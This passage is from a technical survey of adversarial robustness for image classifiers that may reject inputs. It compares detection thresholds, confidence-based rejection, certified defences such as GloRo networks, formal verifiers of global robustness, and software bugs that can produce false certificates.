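The widest band has by far the lowest adversarial error, but it rejects nearly half of the unaltered images. Tramèr's robust risk with detection counts an image as a failure if either kind of error occurs, and it ranks the thresholds differently. If an attacker can get an image mislabelled, the image starts within ε − γ of the boundary. When γ is at least ε/2, that is also within γ, so the classifier already rejects or mislabels the unaltered image. The risk then equals the natural error, which is 37.1% for γ = 4/255 and 50.3% for γ = 8/255. Without rejection it is 50.9%. By this measure the middle threshold is the best, and the widest is hardly better than never rejecting. (The calculation assumes an exact boundary check, so the real risks may be higher.)

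Laidlaw and Feizi also trained networks with an extra reject output, a method they call CARL, and tested them with six attacks designed to make the network give a wrong label instead of rejecting. Against one CARL network, the individual attacks succeeded on 13.5% to 30.1% of images, and at least one attack succeeded on 35.8%. That network rejected 30.0% of unaltered images and labelled 68.1% correctly. It was more accurate than the boundary rule at γ = 4/255, which had about the same rejection rate, but its adversarial error was higher.

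The comparison favours the boundary rule because they attacked it only with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard gradient search, and not with the six methods. Neither test covered forced rejections, which their definition doesn't penalize. Under the boundary rule, forcing a rejection is easier than forcing a wrong label, because the attacker only has to reach the near edge of the band.

### Rejecting inputs with low confidence

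Confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT), a method from 2020, trains a network on attacked images with softened labels, so that a confidence threshold can reject such images.

In *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, Pang and colleagues (2022) use both the probability of the network's top label and the probability it gives to the correct label. If the top label's probability is above 1/2, that label is correct exactly when the correct label's probability is also above 1/2. Knowing both probabilities would therefore be enough to separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly, but the correct label of a new input is unknown. Pang and colleagues train an additional output to help estimate the correct label's probability. This estimate can be wrong, and an attacker can target it.

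Chen and colleagues retested both methods with attacks aimed at each method's rejection score. They set the thresholds to reject 5% of correctly labelled validation images on CIFAR-10 and 1% on MNIST. The table gives robust accuracy with rejection allowed, where rejecting an unaltered image still counts as an error. Training used only the smaller perturbation radius for each dataset.

| Method | CIFAR-10: unaltered images rejected | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | MNIST, 0.3 | MNIST, 0.4 |
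|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, no rejection | 0% | 47.6% | 10.8% | 84.7% | 0% |
| The same with a confidence threshold | 13.0% | 50.0% | 10.5% | 91.6% | 0% |
| Pang and colleagues' method | 12.1% | 48.8% | 11.3% | 91.2% | 0% |
| CCAT | 9.1% | 27.7% | 8.8% | 83.2% | 75.5% |

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a confidence threshold gained 2.4 points over the network without rejection, and Pang and colleagues' method gained 1.2. These gains are small given that each method was trained only once and tested on 1,000 images. CCAT was about 20 points behind.

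CCAT did far better on MNIST at radius 0.4, where it scored 75.5% and the other methods in the table scored zero. But this result depends on letting CCAT reject slightly altered digits. It fails on 24.5% of digits if it can reject any altered version without penalty, and on 25.2% if it must label every version altered by up to 0.004. If it must label every version altered by up to 0.02, it fails on 99.4%, nearly all of them through the forced rejections mentioned earlier.

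A change of 0.02 is about five steps of an 8-bit image, so an ordinary image file can store it. On CIFAR-10, CCAT's failure rate reaches 100% at a change of 0.4/255, which is less than half a step and too small for such a file to store. The MNIST result is therefore better evidence of a practical problem.

Measured robustness also depended on the attack. CCAT's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 16/255 was 38.2% under the attack its developers had proposed for evaluating it, but 8.8% under an attack that sought high confidence in each wrong label in turn.

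### A consistency check scored along the whole curve

Chen and colleagues propose a defence called CPR, which uses the same kind of check as the boundary rule, with a search radius of about 1.4/255 for CIFAR-10 and SVHN and 0.1 for MNIST. They attacked CPR with one group of methods that try to make it accept an image and mislabel it, and another group that try to make it reject. Using both groups let them measure the whole curve, from α = 0, where rejecting an altered image does not count as a failure, to α = 1, where every rejection does.

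| Dataset and radius | Base training | Robust accuracy without rejection | With CPR, α = 0 | With CPR, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | Adversarial | 84.7% | 96.1% | 12.3% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | TRADES | 89.3% | 95.8% | 0.4% |
| SVHN, 8/255 | Adversarial | 45.1% | 55.8% | 42.6% |
| SVHN, 8/255 | TRADES | 52.0% | 62.0% | 51.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial | 47.6% | 56.7% | 44.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TRADES | 48.7% | 57.1% | 45.9% |

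The last column uses the single most successful attack for forcing rejections, so the combined attacks might lower its values further. CPR does better than its base network in every row at α = 0 and worse in every row at α = 1. The loss at α = 1 is small for the photographs but almost total for MNIST, because MNIST's rejected band is much wider. An attacker who can move a digit by 0.3 can force a rejection if the base network gives a different label to some input within 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 of the digit, and both base networks have a robust accuracy of 0% at 0.4.

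On MNIST, the ranking of CPR and a confidence threshold depends on the cost function for rejection. With TRADES networks, CPR has the lower total robust loss if rejecting altered digits is free (0.042 against 0.060) or if the cost falls steeply with distance from the original digit (0.058 against 0.065 for the ramp with t = 4). With a linear ramp, CPR's loss is about three times that of the threshold (0.292 against 0.095).

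That last figure is uncertain because Chen and colleagues measured the curve at ten values of α, none between 0.5 and 1, and interpolated linearly between those two. Most of the rise in CPR's error falls in this gap, so the true loss could be much lower or higher. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the TRADES version of CPR had the lowest loss under every cost function they tried.

The results also suggest that CPR's search misses some nearby labels. At α = 0, the earlier bound on rejected bands holds for any number of classes. With an exact search, it would limit the TRADES version's failures at radius 0.4 to 10.7% of digits, the base network's failure rate at radius 0.3. The measured rate was 13.3%, so either the search accepted digits that it should have rejected, or the attacks on the base network missed some vulnerable ones.

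Attacks that ignore the rejection rule made CPR look stronger than it is. On SVHN, the TRADES version of CPR kept 71.1% accuracy at α = 0 under AutoAttack, but 62.9% under an attack that also made CPR's own search return the wrong label. Results varied even more among attacks designed to force rejections. On MNIST with ordinary adversarial training, three of these attacks left accuracies of 65.8%, 50.9% and 12.3% at α = 1, so an evaluation that used only the first would have reported more than five times the accuracy left by the third.

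### Selective classification and detectors in 2026

Research on selective classification, another name for classification with a reject option, often averages results over all thresholds instead of fixing one. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) does this for seven adversarial training methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It also introduces evidential adversarial training (EV-AT), in which the network outputs an amount of evidence for each label. The system rejects the input if the evidence is spread too evenly, and otherwise answers with the label that has the most evidence. Training penalizes the network if an attack can shift the evidence.

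Their main score, AUGRC, is the share of inputs that a classifier accepts and mislabels, averaged over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. These are three of their results for CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255:

| Training method | Robust accuracy | AUGRC | Lowest AUGRC possible at that accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 51.6% | 12.3% | 11.7% |
| IKL-AT, the most accurate of the seven | 56.2% | 11.3% | 9.6% |
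| EV-AT | 55.4% | 10.7% | 10.0% |

The last column follows from the definition of the score. If a network mislabels a share e of the attacked images, its AUGRC is at least e²/2, even if every mistake is less confident than every correct answer, because at high coverage the classifier has to accept some mistakes. EV-AT exceeds its minimum by 0.7 points and ordinary adversarial training by 0.6, so EV-AT's advantage comes from making fewer mistakes, not from ranking them better. IKL-AT exceeds its minimum by 1.7 points, which supports the finding by Sournac and colleagues that a method can gain robust accuracy while becoming worse at recognizing its own mistakes.

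In the main experiments, the test attacks target the label, not the rejection score, and the results don't include forced rejections. An attack that concentrated the evidence on a wrong label might therefore do more damage. An average over thresholds also doesn't describe any single classifier, because an operator has to fix a threshold before an attack. The paper's results at a 5% risk, where at most 5% of accepted labels may be wrong, are easier to interpret. In one set of tests at this risk, three earlier methods can accept only 18% to 26% of attacked images.

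In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) attack the rejection rule directly. They leave an existing classifier unchanged and train a second network, the verifier, on images altered to mislead both networks. The system rejects an input if the verifier assigns too low a probability to the classifier's answer. The thresholds reject about 5% of unaltered images. An attacker has to make the classifier output a chosen wrong label and make the verifier assign that label enough probability to avoid rejection.

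With changes of up to 8/255 in ℓ∞, about 57% of successful attacks on the classifier got past the verifier on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and 51% did on STL-10, another set of photographs. Four other detectors, each attacked through its own score, let through about 97% to 100% of attacks. On CIFAR-10, all four nearly always scored attacked images as more normal than unaltered ones. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the verifier was much weaker against changes of up to 3.0 in ℓ2, which weren't included in its training. About 95% of those attacks succeeded, compared with 38% on STL-10.

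These percentages cover only images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack and gave the attacker's chosen wrong label afterwards, but they can be roughly converted to robust accuracy. The CIFAR-10 classifier labels 93% of unaltered images correctly, at least 96% of the attacks on it succeed, and the verifier accepts 57% of the successful attacks. An attacker can therefore get a wrong label accepted on about 51% of all images. The classifier mislabels another 7% without any attack, so its robust accuracy with rejection allowed is at most about 42%.

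That is lower than the 47.6% Chen and colleagues measured for the adversarially trained network without rejection, but that network labels only 85% of unaltered images correctly. Vashagh and Razavi-Far didn't test whether an attacker can force rejections.

In *USAD*, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) present a detector that compares each batch of inputs with a reference set of unaltered images. It flags the batch if the network's features are spread differently or respond differently to random noise, and it wrongly flags about 5% of unaltered batches. They tested an adaptive attack on CIFAR-10 at 4/255 that tried to keep the test statistic low. The attack reduced the detection rate for batches of 10 attacked images from 100% to 82%, but the system still detected every batch of 30 or more.

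Robustness definitions for single inputs don't fit this system, because its decision about one image depends on the rest of the batch. It flagged only 35% of batches when ordinary PGD attacks altered 10 of the 50 images in each. If an operator rejects a flagged batch, they also reject its 40 unaltered images, so an attacker can get other people's inputs rejected. Zhou and colleagues suggest using a flag to trigger other defences or a human inspection, which would avoid some of this harm.

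### Figures that place a claim under a definition

Vashagh and Razavi-Far recommend that an evaluation attack each detector directly, check that every altered image stays within the radius, and report how often the attack succeeded. To place a result under a definition, a reader also needs:

- the dataset, the distance, the radius ε and the number of test images;
- the shares of unaltered images that the classifier labels correctly, mislabels and rejects, at a threshold fixed before the attack;
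- the share of images for which any attack within ε got a wrong label accepted;
- the share for which any attack within αε forced a rejection, at several values of α up to 1;
- the overlap between these groups.

The overlap can greatly change the robust risk with detection. The CARL network described above had an adversarial error of 35.8% and rejected 30.0% of unaltered images. Its robust risk with detection is 35.8% if the attacks succeeded on all the images that it rejects unaltered, and 65.8% if they succeeded on none of them. The published percentages aren't enough to determine where in this range the risk falls.

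The results from Chen and colleagues are detailed enough for a reader to score a classifier under the strict local definition (α = 1), with rejection allowed (α = 0), or at any α in between that they tested. To apply a fixed penalty for rejection, a reader also needs separate counts of the images for which an attacker can force only a rejection (⊥) and those for which an attacker can force a wrong label.

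Attacks that only compare altered images with the natural images they came from cannot assess global robustness with ⊥. An attack on a global claim can start from any accepted input, including images of static. A single conflicting pair refutes the claim, but no number of failed searches can confirm it.

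## Certificates and formal verification of local and global robustness

A certificate proves that no change within a given radius alters an input's label, which a failed attack can't prove. To cover the whole input space, a classifier can reject any input it can't certify, or a program can compare two copies of a network on every pair of nearby inputs. So far, both approaches work only for small radii or small networks, and a mistake in the software can invalidate the proof.

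### From a local certificate to a global guarantee

The ε/2 construction described earlier turns local certificates into a global guarantee. It uses a certifier, a program that tries to prove that the original classifier's label stays constant within ε/2 of a given input, and returns ⊥ whenever the proof fails. The resulting classifier is globally robust with ⊥ at radius ε by the midpoint argument of Leino and colleagues. If two accepted inputs are within ε of each other, the point halfway between them is within ε/2 of both, so both must have the label that the original classifier gives that point.

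The proof uses only the certificates at the two accepted inputs, so it holds even if the new classifier rejects the midpoint. It also holds if the midpoint falls between the pixel values that an image file can store, as long as the certificates cover all real-valued inputs.

The guarantee holds even if the certifier misses some proofs and so underestimates margins, but the classifier then rejects more inputs than necessary. Classifier 1 from the number line switches from A to B at 2, so with ε = 1 an exact certifier makes it reject everything from 1.5 to 2.5. If a cautious certifier can prove only half of each input's true margin, the classifier rejects everything from 1 to 3. Overestimating margins, however, invalidates the proof. If a faulty certifier doubles each margin, the classifier rejects only 1.75 to 2.25, so it accepts 1.7 as A and 2.3 as B even though they are less than ε apart.

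### How a GloRo network certifies an input

Leino and colleagues build the certifier into the network as one more output and call the result a GloRo network, short for "globally robust". It relies on a Lipschitz bound Kᵢ for each label's score, which means that moving the input by a distance d changes score i by at most Kᵢd. If label j has the highest score, the score for ⊥ is

y⊥ = max over i ≠ j of { yᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)ε }

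The network outputs label j only if yⱼ exceeds y⊥. Suppose there are two labels with scores 5 and 3, and both bounds are 1. At radius 0.5, the ⊥ score is 3 + (1 + 1) × 0.5 = 4, so the network accepts the input. Within that radius, the top score can't fall below 4.5 and the other can't rise above 3.5. At radius 1.2, the ⊥ score is 5.4, so the network rejects the input. The bounds now allow the top score to fall to 3.8 and the other to rise to 4.2. A network that runs this check at radius 0.5 on every input is globally robust at radius 1.

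The formula assumes that one score falls while the other rises, both as fast as possible. A tighter version directly bounds how fast the difference between the two scores can change, which helps when the scores tend to rise and fall together.

Leino and colleagues find the bounds layer by layer. A layer of weights can stretch the distance between two inputs by at most a fixed factor, called its operator norm. ReLU, the usual activation function, replaces negative numbers with zero and can't stretch distances. The product of the layers' operator norms is therefore a valid bound for the whole network. This bound applies to the entire input space, so it needs computing only once, after training, and certifying a new input takes hardly longer than classifying it.

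For an ordinary network, this product is far too large to certify anything at a useful radius. GloRo training treats ⊥ as an extra class that is never the correct label. The loss penalizes the network on any training image where the correct label's score doesn't exceed the ⊥ score, which encourages large leads and small Lipschitz bounds. A variant modelled on TRADES weighs accuracy and robustness separately.

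Leino and colleagues prove that using one global bound needn't limit what a network can certify, even though a network can be steep in some places and flat in others. If some network certifies a finite set of points with separate local bounds, another function certifies the same points, with the same labels, using a single global bound. Its scores grow steadily with distance from a boundary drawn halfway between neighbouring points of different classes. Training may not find such a function, a limitation shared with the existence proof by Yang and colleagues.

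### Certified accuracy and rejection rates

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network both labels correctly and certifies. In 2021, GloRo networks achieved these results for ℓ2 changes:

| Dataset | Radius | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.0% | 97.8% | 95.7% |
| MNIST | 1.58 | 97.0% | 81.9% | 62.8% |
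| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 77.0% | 69.2% | 58.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.141 | 35.5% | 32.3% | 22.4% |

The true robust accuracy of each network lies between the last two columns. Some of the gap between them comes from loose Lipschitz bounds. On CIFAR-10, a search for the network's steepest slopes found values of about 70% of the computed bound. If these were the steepest slopes, certified accuracy would rise from 58% to about 64%.

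Randomized smoothing reached 64.2% on CIFAR-10 at the same radius, but it took more than ten hours to certify the test set, compared with 0.4 seconds for the GloRo network.

Certified accuracy has improved a good deal since then. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) cites 78.1% as the best result on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.141. By the midpoint argument, a network with that certified accuracy that rejects whatever it can't certify at 0.141 is globally robust at 0.282, and its robust risk with detection at that radius is 21.9%. For MNIST at 0.3, the paper still gives the 2021 figure of 95.7% as the best. These radii are small compared with the smallest measured ℓ2 distance between CIFAR-10 classes, which is 3.61.

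Certified accuracy doesn't distinguish between rejecting an image and mislabelling it. Leino and Fredrikson (2021) report in *Relaxing Local Robustness* that the Tiny ImageNet network rejects 63.9% of images. It correctly labels and certifies 22.4%, so the remaining 13.7% get a wrong label with a valid certificate. For the CIFAR-10 network, the published figures only show that it rejects between 18.6% and 41.6% of unaltered images. The lower bound is the share it labels correctly but can't certify.

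### Images that fit two classes

Some of these rejections occur because the standard certificate is stricter than necessary. Each satellite image in the EuroSAT dataset has one of ten labels, but an image labelled "highway" may show a road through a field. An attacker who changes the prediction from "highway" to "annual crop" does little harm, but a standard certificate must still rule out this change. The standard GloRo network rejected 39% of the highway images in the test set.

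Leino and Fredrikson let the network certify a set of labels. A network is top-k robust at an input if the set of its k highest-scoring labels stays the same within ε. Suppose "highway" scores 5, "annual crop" 4.8 and "forest" 1, with all bounds equal to 1 and a radius of 0.5. The standard ⊥ score is 5.8, which exceeds 5, so the network rejects the image. But "forest" can't overtake the other two, since 1 + 1 = 2 is below 4.8, so the network can certify the pair {highway, annual crop}.

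A network can meet the standard robustness requirement without being top-2 robust. With scores of 5, 3 and 2.9, the first label is safe at radius 0.5, but the third can overtake the second, which changes the top pair. Relaxed top-K robustness therefore requires only that the network be top-k robust for some k up to K. Affinity robustness also requires the certified set of top labels to fit inside one of a list of permitted groups, such as "highway" with "river".

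The effect on rejection at radius 0.141 was:

| Dataset | Guarantee | Unaltered images rejected | Correct label in the certified set |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | Standard | 20.4% | 74.9% |
| EuroSAT | Up to 3 labels | 7.3% | 90.8% |
| EuroSAT | Any class with highway and river | 17.0% | 79.8% |
| EuroSAT | The same, plus two crop classes together | 15.1% | 81.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Standard | 64.0% | 28.1% |
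| CIFAR-100 | Up to 5 labels | 56.2% | 36.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Labels from one of 20 broader categories | 59.9% | 32.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Standard | 63.9% | 22.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Up to 5 labels | 44.7% | 27.7% |

The last column isn't comparable between rows, because an answer of three labels is more likely to include the right one. The fall in rejections is more meaningful. The network allowed up to three labels certified 72% of the highway images that the standard network had rejected. The relaxation helps little on CIFAR-100, where more than half of the images stay uncertified even with five labels allowed, so ambiguous images can't be the main reason for rejection there.

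The midpoint argument also applies to sets of labels. If the network certifies sets at radius ε/2 for two inputs within ε of each other, each set consists of the top-scoring labels at the midpoint, so one must contain the other. An input certified as {highway} can lie within ε of one certified as {highway, annual crop}, but not of one certified as {annual crop}.

### Proving robustness for pairs of inputs

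In *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, Anan Kabaha and Dana Drachsler Cohen measure a network's confidence as the difference between its highest class score and the next highest. A network is δ-globally robust for a class if, whenever it picks that class with confidence of at least δ, no allowed change to the input alters the label. Their program, VHAGaR, looks for the smallest such δ, which certifying one input at a time doesn't reveal.

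A classifier that returns ⊥ whenever the lead is below δ is globally robust in the sense of Leino and colleagues. The guarantee is slightly stronger than their definition requires, because the neighbours of an accepted input keep its label even if the classifier would reject them. This condition is asymmetric, like the older version that Athavale and colleagues relaxed.

If every score has Lipschitz bound K, a lead above 2Kε is enough to meet the stronger condition, which protects all neighbours within ε. By the earlier rule for bounded scores, half that lead, anything above Kε, is enough to prevent conflicts between accepted inputs. For the earlier scores of 5 and 3, with K = 1 and ε = 1.5, the lead of 2 is above Kε = 1.5 but below 2Kε = 3, so it meets only the threshold for preventing conflicts.

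VHAGaR writes the network as a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here those variables indicate whether each ReLU is on or off. The program contains two copies of the network, one for the original input and one for the altered input. Finding a pair of inputs that breaks the property raises the lower bound on δ, and proving that no such pair exists above some lead lowers the upper bound. An operator can stop the search at any time and safely use the upper bound as a threshold.

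With a three-hour limit, VHAGaR's two bounds differed by 1.9 on average, compared with 154.7 for Marabou, an existing verifier. In one test, the allowed change was to blacken a 3 by 3 square at the centre of an MNIST image, and VHAGaR found the exact lead above which this can't turn a "2" into a "3". VHAGaR also handles changes in brightness and position. The ε/2 construction doesn't cover these changes, because it relies on a midpoint that halves the distance between two inputs, and these changes aren't defined by such a distance.

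The proof covers every possible image, including static, so the threshold may be higher than natural inputs require.

### Verifiers from 2026

Athavale and colleagues verify thresholds on confidence computed with softmax, which converts the network's scores into probabilities that sum to 1. For confidence to exceed τ, the top score must exceed the next highest by at least ln(τ/(1 − τ)), or about 2.2 for τ = 0.9. Their program, TwoSafe, passes whole sets of inputs through two copies of the network at once.

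The sets are zonotopes. A zonotope contains every point reached by starting at a centre and adding several fixed directions, each multiplied by its own number between −1 and 1. A verifier can compute exactly how a layer of weights transforms a zonotope, but it must approximate the effect of a ReLU whose input may be positive or negative. If it analyses the two copies separately and subtracts the results, the approximation errors from both copies remain in the difference. TwoSafe avoids much of this error by also computing a third zonotope for the difference itself.

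Setting up the inputs takes some care. For a value between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, TwoSafe represents the two inputs as

x = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05b

y = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05c

where a, b and c each range from −1 to 1. The shared number a moves both inputs together, while b and c can move them apart by at most 0.1. This describes exactly the pairs of values that are within 0.1 of each other.

At the output, TwoSafe checks whether the two copies could pick different labels with both leads above the required level. If it can't rule this out, it splits the set and tries again, until it has a proof, a real counterexample or no time left. The table shows the lowest confidence threshold that it proved for the symmetric condition, which is equivalent to the ⊥ definition, within two hours:

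| Task | Inputs | ReLUs | ε | Lowest τ proved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting bar exam results | 4 | 7 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 2 s |
| Classifying particles at CERN | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 0.8 | 58 s |
| Avoiding aircraft collisions | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.6 | 6,914 s |
| Recognizing activity from wearable sensors | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.9 | 11 s |

The previous verifier for this kind of property had handled only networks of up to 15 ReLUs, and it ran out of memory on the activity network. The ability to reject made a difference on that network. At ε = 0.01, TwoSafe proved the asymmetric condition only at τ = 0.99. It found a counterexample to the symmetric condition at τ = 0.6, so the network's operator needs a threshold above 0.6, and the proof supports 0.9.

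These networks are still small, and the radii are tiny. The activity network's inputs run from −1 to 1, so an ε of 0.01 is 0.5% of the range, about a sixth of the usual 8/255 of the range for images. The collision proof covers only a box within the input space. The activity network was also easier to verify than its size suggests, probably because its training penalized large weights.

Fukuda and colleagues work on larger networks but prove a Reluplex-style property, a bound on how much an output can change. Their program, SABRE, uses branch and bound, which splits a problem whenever the approximate bounds are too loose to settle it. Earlier methods split on the sign of one neuron's input, whereas SABRE splits on the sign of the difference between that neuron's inputs in the two copies of the network. In a tiny example, splitting on the difference limits the output difference to between −0.067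 and 0.15, compared with −0.15 and 0.15 when splitting on a neuron.

The tests covered 817 problems on networks of 305 to 9,518 neurons, with time limits from seven minutes to two hours. RaVeN, an approximate verifier that SABRE runs first, solved 115 problems, and splitting solved another 204, leaving about 60% unsolved. On CIFAR-10, the older splitting method solved 31 extra problems, compared with 23 for SABRE.

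For images, the term "global" overstates the scope, because both inputs must lie in a box around one chosen image, and even the largest box allows each pixel value to differ from that image by only 12/256. The global robustness with ⊥ obtained by rejecting inputs with small leads would therefore hold only inside each box.

### Certified detection for existing classifiers

Many operators can't retrain their classifier. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, October 2026) leaves the classifier unchanged and adds a detector that rejects inputs for which the top class's score is suspiciously close to the runner-up's.

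Suppose the network labels x as A, and an attacker moves it by at most ε in ℓ2 distance to x̂, which gets the label B. A led B at x, and B leads A at x̂, so the difference between the two scores has changed by at least the sum of the two leads. If L bounds how fast the network's whole list of scores can change, this difference can change by at most √2·L·ε. Therefore:

lead at x̂ ≤ √2·L·ε − lead at x

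The detector doesn't have access to x, but the lead at x is never negative, so rejecting every input with a lead of √2·L·ε or less catches every successful attack within ε, however the attacker found it. Half that threshold would be enough if an attack counted as successful only when the detector also accepted the original. The full threshold also covers originals that the detector rejects, as the full-radius check did on the number line.

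This gives a complete guarantee for a network designed to have a known, small L. For an ordinary network, any bound on L that can be computed is too large to be useful, so Zhang and colleagues estimate a local value from the received input and a slightly altered copy. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, their detectors rejected every tested attack within the radius, and the estimate was high enough to certify 62% to 82% of those rejections.

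That percentage covers only the attacks in the test, so a different attack could produce a lower one. Checking whether the estimate was high enough also requires the original image, which researchers have in an experiment but an operator doesn't. The detector provides no proof for an input it accepts.

The share of unaltered images rejected varies widely. On a large ImageNet network at radius 0.1, the method caught all tested attacks and rejected 3.6% of unaltered images. On the standard CIFAR-10 network at radius 0.5, one of the detectors rejected 93.6% of unaltered images. Adversarial training of the network reduced this to 32.2%, and the detector still caught at least 99% of attacks.

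### Guarantees that rest on sampling

Randomized smoothing uses a finite number of noisy copies of each input, so its certificates hold only with high probability. Leino and colleagues put the usual chance of a false certificate at around 0.1%, which would allow about ten in a test set of 10,000. If a classifier rejects every input that smoothing can't certify at ε/2, two accepted inputs within ε of each other can get different labels only if at least one certificate is false. For any fixed pair, the chance of this is at most about 0.2%. An attacker who can submit the same input many times, with new noise each time, is much more likely to get a false certificate.

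An even weaker approach is to check local robustness at many sampled inputs and infer a global threshold from the results. VHAGaR's lower bounds on the required lead were on average 9.2 times as high as those from sampling a dataset, and 25.6 times as high as those from random images. An operator who relied on the sampled thresholds would accept inputs at leads where VHAGaR had shown that global robustness fails.

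### What can void a certificate

Tobler and colleagues found three ways to make the original GloRo software issue false certificates. The first exploited a bug in the calculation of Lipschitz bounds. They repeatedly halved the weights in one layer of an ordinary MNIST network and doubled those in the next. The halving and doubling cancel out, so the true bounds barely change, but the software computed tiny ones. It then reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at radius 1.58, but Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test digits, all of them certified. Anyone could publish such a network online and advertise it as robust.

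The second bug was in how the software compared scores. When every label had the same score, the software certified the input at any radius, even though such an input lies exactly on the decision boundary. An attacker who knows the network can search for such inputs, and Tobler and colleagues found them for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. The third problem is floating-point rounding. When weights are very small, it can produce a Lipschitz bound of 0, and the software then treats the network as constant.

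The design is also flawed because the software estimates each layer's operator norm by power iteration, which approaches the true value from below. Power iteration starts from a random vector and repeatedly applies the layer's weights to it. For example, a layer that doubles the first of two values and leaves the second unchanged has an operator norm of 2, but starting from (1, 1), power iteration gives 1.581, then 1.955, then 1.997. With a radius of 1, the first estimate would certify an input with a lead of 1.8, even though that lead could change by 2. More iterations make the error tiny but never produce a proven upper bound.

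A correct certificate can also use the wrong distance. The ℓ2 radius of 0.141 in the CIFAR-10 results is 36/255. If an attacker raises or lowers all 3,072 values of an image by 1/255, the smallest possible step, the ℓ2 distance is about 55/255, so the certificate doesn't apply. It covers one-step changes to at most 1,296 values. Changing every value by 8/255, the usual ℓ∞ radius, puts the image far outside the certified ℓ2 radius.

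### A formally verified certifier

To rule out such bugs, Tobler and colleagues wrote a new certifier in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks programs against mathematical specifications. Their specification requires that if the certifier approves an output at radius ε, no input within ε of the original gets a different label.

The program first computes Lipschitz bounds for every pair of labels, then uses them to check each output. It replaces power iteration with Gram iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a matrix by its own transpose and approaches the operator norm from above. For the layer in the example, Gram iteration gives successive bounds of 2.236, 2.031 and 2.001, all of which are safe to use. The program calculates with exact fractions, rounds them only where it can bound the error, and always rounds square roots up.

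On an MNIST network with eight hidden layers, the verified software certified 95.74% of test digits at radius 0.3, compared with 95.76% for the unverified software. On Fashion-MNIST at radius 0.25, its certified accuracy was 79.54%. Computing the bounds took 20 minutes, after which checking an output takes about eight milliseconds. The extra assurance therefore adds almost no rejections, at least on these networks.

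The certifier's main limitation is that it handles only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms (the constants that most networks add at each layer). On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.141, such a network reached 35.95% certified accuracy, compared with 78.1% for the best unverified result. The proof also assumes a few standard theorems about matrices, and it assumes exact arithmetic, whereas a deployed network rounds its results. Tobler and colleagues acknowledge that some floating-point problems remain.

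Athavale and colleagues checked their core theorems in Isabelle, a proof assistant. That supports the method, but not the program that implements it or the commercial solver that the program calls.

### Stable labels and correct labels

Because a certificate proves a stable label and not a correct one, a confidently mislabelled image can pass. Subtracting certified accuracy from the share of images that a network certifies shows how often this happens:

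| Dataset | Radius | Certified | Certified and correct | Certified and wrong | Share of certified labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 83.7% | 79.5% | 4.1% | 5% |
| EuroSAT | 0.141 | 79.6% | 74.9% | 4.7% | 6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.141 | 36.0% | 28.1% | 7.9% | 22% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.141 | 36.1% | 22.4% | 13.7% | 38% |

The first row comes from the verified certifier, so software bugs don't explain the wrong labels.

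Certified labels are still correct more often than the network's labels in general. On CIFAR-100, the same network mislabels 53% of all test images but only 22% of those it certifies. Rejecting uncertified inputs therefore also removes many ordinary mistakes, presumably because images with small leads are harder to classify. This is a statistical pattern in the test data, and no theorem guarantees it for new images.

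A verifier would need a formal definition of each class to prove that labels are correct. For a collision-avoidance system, engineers can specify which advice is unsafe in each region of the input space, and Leino and Fredrikson certified such a property. For photographs, the only available definition is a finite set of labelled examples.
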